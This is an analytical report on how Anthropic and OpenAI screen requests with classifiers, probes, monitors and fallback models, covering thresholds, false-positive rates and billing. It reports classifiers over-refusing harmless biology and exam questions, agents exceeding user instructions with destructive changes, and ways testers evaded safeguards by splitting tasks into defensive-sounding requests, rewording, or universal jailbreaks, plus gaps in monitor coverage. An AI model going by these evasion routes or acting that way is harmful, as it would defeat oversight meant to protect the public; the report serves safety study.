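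A single odd token can easily skew the score of such a simple probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. Each training label also covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is over. If a harmful and a harmless conversation open with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, which let the probe score the shared opening as harmless. The probe performed best with both changes.

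On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The two made fairly different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers.

The final system, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. It then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. This takes about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade. If reading one exchange with the large classifier takes one unit of compute, the cascade used about a third of a unit per exchange on the small classifier and a tenth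 on the large one, or 0.43 in all, while the final system uses about 0.055.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

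The fall in cost is the clearest result. The paper's headline comparison, between the final system's 0.05% refusal rate and the 0.38% from 2025, overstates how much refusals improved. The researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new methods cut refusals by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced. These figures count every refusal, including refusals of real attacks, so they are not false-positive rates.

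The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the old design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have found about four on average, but even at that rate they would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. The protected model, some of the questions and the payments also changed between rounds.

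### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI has used AI models to check other models' answers since before GPT-5. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that scanned for prompts about chemical and biological threats on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The two-stage check on GPT-5.3-Codex applied a similar approach to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), by July 2026 a single design covered both fields on all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

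The two stages work much as they did on GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI now runs more than one topic classifier on Sol and Terra. A flag from any of them triggers the second stage, a "safety reasoner", which blocks answers in high-risk categories.

Anthropic's first stage detects attempts to get harmful material, while OpenAI's detects subjects such as biology. Recognising a subject is probably easier, which helps the system catch more risky requests, but it also sends honest biologists' questions on to the stage that uses more computing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches, and screening by subject may be part of the reason.

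The two companies also use their written rules differently. Anthropic generates examples from its rules and trains a classifier on them, so changing the policy means generating new examples and retraining. OpenAI's safety reasoner applies a written policy directly. OpenAI has released a similar open-weight model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that outside developers can supply their own rules and definitions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the internal version by rewarding consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI can now update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it often launches a model with strict rules and adjusts them later.

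This flexibility requires extra time and computing, and sometimes reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the open model.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which, like Anthropic's probes, read the main model's internal state. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm on a harmless request should therefore briefly delay the answer rather than block it.

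OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases on Sol and Terra and kept it for GPT-6 Astra. Activations differ between models, so the company must retrain and retune these classifiers for each one. A classifier that takes only text as input is easier to reuse across models.

### How well OpenAI's monitor works

OpenAI tested the complete GPT-5.6 monitor on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and artificial cases. Recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the monitor missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases it should have flagged. These figures are hard to judge because the system card gives no false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

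Checking both prompts and answers improves the monitor's recall more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on answers, both well below the overall figure. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers, and the overall figure was less than a point above the latter. The two cybersecurity checks probably miss many of the same cases, which limits the benefit of using both. OpenAI tries to reduce this kind of overlap in biology by training the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

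An outside test by the biosecurity group SecureBio is more informative because it includes harmless requests. It measured the whole protected model, including its trained refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Safeguards against deliberate attack remain weaker in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 before launch, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expects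 further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's own automated search for attacks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the best attack it found, the model completed 83.0% of a set of security tasks when the company switched blocking off and 10.0% when the safeguards were on. After further fixes, the model completed none of the tasks with that attack. This shows that OpenAI could fix a known weakness, but gives little indication of how many others remain.

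### How much the detector reads

A developer also has to choose how much material to give the detector. The least intrusive choice is the user's latest message alone, which is quick to check but easy to misread. "Now do the same for the other one" could refer to anything, and "how do I kill the child process?" is a routine programming question that looks alarming only to someone who doesn't know the term. Some developers rely partly on checks of user input. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists input filters for customers who build on the model, along with a fixed opening instruction about xAI's safety policy.

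Reading the answer as well shows what the model is supplying, but it requires more computing and occasionally causes a pause. Reading the whole conversation helps with requests that become harmful gradually, which many of the attackers in the 2025 Anthropic study tried. The extra delay can be modest because a classifier can store and reuse its work on earlier messages. But one alarming message can affect how the system treats harmless ones that follow, as with the repeated blocks on Fable 5.

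Files, search results and stored memory matter most for agents, which may read thousands of pages for every line the user types. A detector that ignored this material would miss instructions or stolen code inside a document. Including it makes each check longer and creates false positives, such as when a programmer asks for a small repair in a project that contains a security manual. It also exposes more private information, some of it about people who have never used the product.

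There is less evidence on how well classifiers handle material this long. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe comparison to 20,000 tokens, about the length of a long report. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and left other settings as an open question. When OpenAI warned of wrongful flags on Astra, it specifically mentioned long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

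Activity across conversations is the hardest data to use. Developers need it to catch attacks split into harmless-looking steps, but to use it they have to keep records and link them to a person or account. A person's unrelated questions about work, health and family could end up in the same review, and a security researcher's normal week may look like the early stages of an attack.

A separate monitor on Astra shows how privacy commitments and technical design can limit this kind of review. It reads an agent's chain of thought, actions and conversation to detect when the agent exceeds its user's instructions. OpenAI runs the monitor alongside the agent so that the agent does not have to wait, but this means a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Some requests from outside software carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them individually but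 cannot join them into a single history or pause the conversation automatically. Because OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, it cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a task.

To detect misuse, OpenAI gives its monitors more context only for users it has assessed as high-risk. Most customers therefore get a narrower check, but so do attackers who have not yet attracted attention. Users whom OpenAI has wrongly assessed as high-risk lose more privacy.

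## Setting the threshold when harmful requests are rare

The developer has to set a detector's threshold, whether the detector reads a single message or weeks of activity. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, most of what a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its error rate is low.

### Why most flags can be wrong

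Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall, so it catches 95 of the 100. Its false-positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags one in every 200 harmless requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

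Of the 5,095 flagged requests, 95 are harmful, so precision is about 1.9%. The filter makes about 53 incorrect flags for each correct one because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, precision would still be only 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise precision to 16%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless requests.

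Accuracy, the share of all requests that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure here. The classifier in the example is 99.5% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Accuracy can also mislead when most requests in a test set are harmful. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet was 93.3% accurate and missed under 1% of harmful queries, but it flagged 16% of harmless ones. The test set had 464 harmful queries and only 100 harmless ones, so the false alarms had little effect on overall accuracy.

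*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same problem in detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector would rate an attacked agent as more suspicious than a normal one about 88% of the time. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. At 0.1%, they calculated a precision of 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every real one.

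Precision also depended on the kind of harmless material. With attacks still at 2%, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult. A classifier that works well on general chat may therefore perform much worse on a service for security professionals, even if attacks are equally rare on both.

### Weighing a wrongful flag against a miss

Low precision is not necessarily a reason to raise the threshold, because a miss may be far worse than a wrongful flag. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of a wrongful flag and M the cost of a miss. If the developer flags the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, since the flag is wrongful only if the request is harmless. If the developer lets it through, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

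p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times worse than a wrongful flag, the developer should flag any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%. That includes a request with a 99.9% chance of being harmless.

By this rule, the classifier in the example is well worth using. The requests it flags have an average 1.9% chance of being harmful, almost 190 times the cut-off. If a wrongful flag counts as one unit of loss, the 5,000 wrongful flags add up to 5,000 units and the five misses to 50,000, for a total of 55,000. Blocking nothing would lead to a loss of 1,000,000 units, and blocking everything would lead to almost the same loss.

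The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and gives a request a score of 99%. If only one in 10,000 requests in live traffic is harmful, the probability that this request is harmful is about 1%, assuming the examples otherwise resemble that traffic. The developer can correct the score if it knows how common harmful requests are, but it can count only the ones it has found.

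The cut-off also depends on what happens after a request is flagged. The table still uses a loss of 10,000 units for a miss, and it uses invented losses for three possible consequences of a flag.

| Consequence of the flag | Cost if wrongful | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model answers | 0.1 | 0.001% |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.01% |
| Account suspension | 1,000 | about 9% |

Fallback lowers the threshold to a tenth of the level for refusal, so it justifies flagging more requests. Even if the weaker model gave an attacker some help, so that fallback prevented only 90% of the harm, the threshold would rise only slightly, to 0.0011%. But milder treatment can still leave users worse off overall. If the lower threshold raised the number of wrongful flags from 5,000 to 60,000, the total burden on users would rise from 5,000 units to 6,000.

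Developers can flag even more conversations when a flag leads only to a later review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on Fable 5. After each answer, the model assesses the conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This false-positive rate is twice the one in the example, but the user has already received the answer, so a mistake takes up some of the reviewers' time and some of the user's privacy without blocking the request. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, and a harmful conversation that both systems overlook does not count as a miss.

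A missed harmful request should do less harm on a less dangerous model, so the rule predicts that the model's classifiers will intervene less often. Consistent with this, SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits, and that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

### Where the cost rule is weak

Developers largely have to guess how much harm a miss would do. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a wrongful flag, the cut-off is a 0.1% chance that the request is harmful. If it is 100,000 times worse, the cut-off is 0.001%. Developers have no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes to base an estimate on, and two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

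A single figure also hides large differences between requests. Missing a request for an exploit that every other model can write does little harm, whereas missing a request for a new pathogen could lead to many deaths. The harm from wrongful flags varies too. A student can ask a blocked question elsewhere, but blocking a defender who needs help repairing a flaw can itself reduce safety, because it may leave a hospital's network open to attack.

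The rule adds up harms to different people. A wrongful flag mostly harms the user, while a miss mostly harms the public. The developer sets the threshold and has its own interests, such as keeping customers and avoiding government intervention. Anthropic's commercial loss from the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 was out of proportion to the harm an attacker could have done with the reported jailbreak. Adding up harms also ignores fairness, so a small delay for each of 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 such delays for one toxicologist.

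The calculation is also less reliable because attackers adapt to the threshold. A recall of 95% is measured on a set of test requests, but a blocked attacker can reword a request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would more likely than not succeed within 14 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a good classifier will reject many rewordings for the same reason, and a long run of flags can draw attention to the account. Anthropic therefore tests its models against an automated attacker that can make 400 calls, learns when the classifiers have blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach.

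Attackers can also split a task into parts that each fall below the threshold. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks, ten of which involved splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic allows, such as asking for a repair and a test to confirm it works. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such requests would also block programmers doing ordinary repairs.

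### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin follows similar reasoning, but the company explains it with diagrams instead of a formula. The diagrams arrange requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Anthropic sets the blocking boundary on the benign side of the point where requests become ambiguous, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The safety margin is the band between that boundary and that point. In cybersecurity, it contains some benign work and overlaps considerably with the low-risk dual-use group.

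The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one kind of request. If the margin is wide, such a jailbreak may unblock only the probably harmless requests inside it, leaving the dangerous ones blocked. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then in this minor category. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak.

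For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It gave several reasons:

- Because of the model's uplift, Anthropic expected people who could profit from attacks to try hard to get past the safeguards.
- It was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough.
- To launch sooner, it put robustness and coverage first and left improvements in precision for later, according to the Anthropic system card.

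The first two reasons mean that the expected harm from missing a harmful request is higher. The third is that the classifier still needs work, and a less precise classifier has to block more harmless requests to catch the same share of harmful ones.

The case for launching this way is that most customers gained and the rest lost little compared with a delay. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback. A biologist whose requests were rerouted to Opus 4.8 would have been using that model anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5. Anthropic did not claim its setting was ideal. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

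The objection is that biologists and security professionals bore the downsides of a launch that mainly benefited others, and fell behind colleagues in other fields. Interconnects accepts the cybersecurity and biology filters in principle but found them "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating.

Anthropic says it charges users for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked in this way therefore pays for the blocked request, and pays separately for the answer from Opus if fallback is on.

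Anthropic's decision still looks better than a delay in the short term, provided the company narrowed the restrictions quickly. That advantage becomes less convincing the longer a broad block lasts, because a more precise classifier could have been ready by then.

A developer can keep a wide safety margin and still expect fewer false positives. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because of the model's stronger hacking abilities. It still expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though more than on Opus 5. It had revised the safeguards and now allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

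### How to read published rates

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct flags and counts all sessions, including those with harmful requests. It is not a rate per request either. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one in a session of 50 requests is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

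The rate per request depends heavily on session length. If 5% of sessions are flagged, the rate is about 0.5% per request when sessions have ten requests, and less than 0.03% when they have 200. These calculations also assume that flags are independent, but one alarming message can cause several in a row. If 5% of sessions had ten flags each in 50 requests, the rate per request would be 1%, ten times that in the first calculation.

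An average can also hide which users the classifier affects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from organisations that tested Fable 5:

- Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%.
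- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures, the model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%.

All of these findings could be true of a product with fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, since most people rarely ask such questions. A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how much the overall block rate depends on the mix of questions. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Without those three subjects, the overall rate would have been 57%. The classifier also blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, in contrast to the result from Vals AI. Fifteen questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and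 exam questions about security may look less risky than practical tasks.

Similarly, limits that affect a small share of total traffic can affect a large share of the traffic from a few organisations. Data Science Dojo reports Anthropic's estimate that its original limits on frontier model development affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% or more of their traffic. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build large models are likely to be heavy users, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

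The share of live traffic that a system refuses limits how high its false-positive rate can be. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of live traffic, so when harmful requests are rare, its false-positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%. The refusal rate also limits precision, which is the share of refused requests that are harmful. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million requests. If only 100 of the million were harmful, precision could be at most 20%, even if the system caught all 100.

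A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. The rate could have fallen from 4% of requests to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. The figure also doesn't show how many more harmful requests got through, although Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. For Opus 5, Anthropic tells users only that "most requests" will not encounter fallback, which means a fallback rate below 50%.

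A reader can calculate precision from recall, the false-positive rate and the share of requests that are harmful, provided all three use the same unit. Recall and the false-positive rate should come from the same threshold, because two systems with similar overall scores can differ greatly at the threshold a developer would use. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), two models had almost identical scores on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall. With each model limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, one caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the other 46.6%.

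Developers should also break down the false-positive rate by subject. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average rate below 1.5% for its classifier across seven sets of harmless prompts, which would still mean up to 15,000 wrongful flags per million harmless requests. The rate was zero on the code and grade-school mathematics sets, but between 2.9% and 6.1% on a set of general instructions, depending on the underlying model.

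Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the necessary figures:

| System | Harmful cases flagged or refused | Harmless cases flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment on Fable 5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 78% of those a stronger classifier flagged | 1% |
| Cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | At or near the maximum on Anthropic's test | Fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |
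| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor | 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | No rate in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra in SecureBio's biology test | 82.9% | 4.7% |

None of these pairs includes the share of live requests that are harmful, so a reader must assume that share to calculate precision. The test material also differs. For the defensive coding figure, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This sample is more realistic than an exam, but Fable's users may ask for different things, and the language model may have misclassified some sessions.

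The choice of test can change whether a model appears to have improved. Using challenging requests from real use and from testers, OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. In SecureBio's test, however, Astra refused more harmless biology requests than Sol did. Both results can be correct, but the second is more relevant to a biologist choosing between the two models.

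## Choosing what happens to a flagged request

The best threshold for flagging a request depends partly on what happens next. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI use five main responses. They refuse, give a safe partial answer, hand the request to a weaker model, hold the answer back for a second check, or pause so the user can decide.

### Five responses compared

| Response | What it prevents | What a legitimate user loses | When it fails |
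|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Any help with that request | The whole answer | The attacker rewords the request or splits it up |
| Safe partial answer | Help with the dangerous detail | The detail, which may be the part they needed | The attacker pieces the detail together from several answers, or a jailbreak defeats the model's training |
| Fallback | Help beyond what the weaker model can give | Quality, and sometimes continuity | The weaker model is good enough for the attack |
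| Delay for a second check | Harmful answers that the second check recognises | Time, or the whole answer if the check is wrong | The second check misses the harm too |
| Pause for the user | Actions the user did not intend | Time and attention | The user intends the harm, or approves without looking |

A refusal leaves the user to work out what to do next. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people to narrow the scope and try again if an allowed request is blocked. It suggests that security staff focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details, and that biologists leave out unnecessary procedural details. This helps an honest user who asked for more than they needed. But the testers from Trajectory Labs also got past Anthropic's safeguards with defensive-sounding requests. OpenAI warns that rewording a request does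 not change whether it is allowed, but a classifier has little information besides the wording.

The model does this narrowing itself when it gives a safe partial answer. An explanation and a patch may be enough for someone repairing a flaw, but they are too little for a penetration tester who has to prove that the flaw is real. This response also relies on the main model's training, which can get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI had switched the classifiers off, although earlier models had refused more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the early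 variant's weakness.

In the earlier example of a two-stage check, the first classifier flagged 50,000 harmless requests, and the second flagged only 1,000 of those. If the developer sent everything the first classifier flagged to a weaker model, those 50,000 harmless requests would get a worse answer. If it held the answers for the second check, 49,000 would get the full answer after a wait and 1,000 would get none. Delaying is the better choice if the wait is short and the second check is much more precise than the first.

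Pausing an agent to ask for the user's approval is useful only if the user and the developer want the same thing. Someone whose agent is about to delete a database knows whether they meant it to, but an attacker whose agent is about to deploy ransomware would approve the action. OpenAI therefore asks users to review cases in which an agent may have exceeded its instructions, and relies on blocks and checks for suspected misuse.

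### Why the second model has to be weaker

Rerouting a flagged request to another model protects the public only if the second model lacks the dangerous capability. When Codex began to reroute traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, OpenAI had not rated the older model High in cybersecurity, so an attacker who was rerouted lost access to the stronger cyber capabilities. If both models could carry out the attack, rerouting would give honest users worse answers without stopping attackers.

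A model can be weak enough in one field and too strong in another, so Anthropic chooses the fallback by category. These were the targets in its apps in late 2026:

| Flagged subject | From Fable models | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No restriction of this kind |
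| Extraction of reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 answers biology questions that are blocked on stronger models, but passes its own flagged cybersecurity requests to another model. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to risky discoveries, so Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, and Anthropic restricts it much as it restricts Fable 5.

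Anthropic doesn't explain why requests flagged for reasoning extraction have no fallback model. One plausible reason is that a rival could also train on an older Claude model's reasoning, so switching models would only change which model's reasoning the rival obtained.

Comparing the two models' abilities can overstate the protection fallback provides, because the weaker model also receives the conversation so far. If Fable has already worked out the hard part of an attack without triggering a flag, Opus 4.8 can read that work and may only need to finish it. Fallback therefore depends on the classifiers flagging the conversation before Fable works out the hard part.

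### How Anthropic's fallback works

In Anthropic's apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, switching is automatic by default. The app runs the blocked request again on the weaker model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. It then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry or send it to a weaker model.

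On the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, customers have to opt in to fallback. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a company may have tested its product with only one model, and an unexpected substitute could break it. Until the customer sets up fallback, the API answers a flagged request with what is formally a successful response, but gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. The response also includes the category of the refusal: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for model development, "reasoning_extraction", or "general_harms" for other areas of the usage policy. The category can be empty if the refusal fits none of these. Developers can use the category to decide what their software does next. It might retry a cybersecurity request on Opus 4.8, for example, but ask a programmer to rewrite a prompt that triggered the reasoning category.

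A customer who opts in can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic limits the choice to a list of permitted models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's testing tool Inspect, gives Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. If that is still correct, customers who name their own fallback get an older model for flagged biology requests than users of the apps do.

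The API switches models only when a classifier declines a request, not when the first model is overloaded. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Requests that the fallback model would normally answer can therefore be refused when a service is busiest.

A classifier can also flag an answer partway through. If the software is displaying text as it arrives, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen but doesn't receive the first model's reasoning. If the software is waiting for the complete answer, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. If there is no fallback model, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer. This keeps software from acting on an incomplete answer, but a person watching the screen may already have read the harmful part.

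After a fallback, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as those requests also have fallback switched on. Anthropic does this so that customers don't keep paying for attempts that the classifiers would predictably decline again. To recognise the conversation, it stores a hash, a fingerprint computed from the earlier messages, instead of the messages themselves. Harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model during this time. Anthropic does not guarantee the full hour, so software has to handle an earlier return to the first model.

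### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. When it blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far, whatever the category. The fallback model's answer costs extra. Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the fallback model's cache, except after refusals by its small Haiku 5.5 model.

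The argument for charging for blocked requests is that attackers learn from them. If blocked requests are free, an attacker can run an automated search for wording that gets through and pay little until it succeeds.

The strongest objection to charging for blocked requests is that customers pay for the developer's mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any answer only when they are flagged for biology, model development or reasoning extraction, where its false-positive rates are lowest, but many of those flags could still be wrong. A developer that earns money from wrongful blocks also has slightly less reason to fix them.

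The charge is also poorly targeted, because it depends on the length of the request rather than how suspicious it looks. If an attacker sends 500-token prompts and a biologist's agent sends its whole working history of 200,000 tokens, one wrongful block costs the biologist as much as 400 blocked attempts cost the attacker, ignoring discounts for cached text.

Charging for refused requests is a reasonable way to make large-scale probing more expensive, but it is hard to justify for an isolated flag on a customer with no history of them. Anthropic already has another way to slow down mass attempts, since every refused request counts against the customer's rate limits. It could charge only after several flags, or refund customers for blocks that turn out to be mistaken. Its billing rules describe the cache credit but no such refund.

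### OpenAI's move from rerouting to extra checks

Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it might block output, route prompts to "safer or less capable models" or escalate a case for enforcement, SC Media reported. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it chose rerouting. OpenAI first applied the checks largely to whole accounts, but planned to check individual requests in most cases later. Affected users could get the stronger model back by joining its trusted access programme. At first, OpenAI notified users of the switch only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, but it promised notices elsewhere within days.

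In mid-2026, OpenAI instead held suspicious GPT-5.6 answers for a second check, and Codex told the user that this could take extra time. If an answer failed, the user saw the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI could also temporarily check every request from an account with heavy recent use that looked risky.

While waiting, the user might see an option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model to which OpenAI did not apply this check. OpenAI said this option would not make Codex switch models without telling the user. A programmer could use Luna for a simple question and wait for the stronger model on a difficult one.

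The main difference from Anthropic's fallback is that an honest user whom the system suspects at first could still get the stronger model's answer on GPT-5.6 after a short wait, while a wrongly flagged user on Fable gets a weaker answer or none. But a user whose request fails OpenAI's check gets nothing from the stronger model, whereas Anthropic's fallback usually gives some answer. By late July 2026, OpenAI's help article still described the check but no longer mentioned the Luna option.

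OpenAI added a pause for user review with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If the monitor suspects that an agent in ChatGPT or Codex has exceeded its instructions, for example by making destructive changes, OpenAI may pause the task and let the user read the findings, compare them with their request and continue the task. The monitor stays on and can pause the task again.

Users can't always resume a stopped task. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a task stopped on the API cannot resume, and the same may be true on mobile phones or when the customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data. OpenAI's monitor covers requests through the newer Responses API only when they use certain features, such as stored reasoning, and it does not cover the older Chat Completions API.

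OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the system card, reports that OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and adjusted its boundary for refusing high-risk requests after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out rules for API models rated High or Critical. These rules should therefore apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the page names only two specialised cybersecurity models.

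Under those rules, OpenAI does not send suspicious API traffic to a weaker model. If activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and the software then receives a "cyber_policy" error. For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI may also block single requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. This is probably because it can't review their records later.

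The closest published guide to how ChatGPT and Codex handle flagged requests to GPT-6.2 Astra is how they handle them for its predecessors. With those models, an extra check ends in either an answer or a block, and work pauses if the agent may have gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI described both safeguards before GPT-6.2 came out, so the details may have changed.

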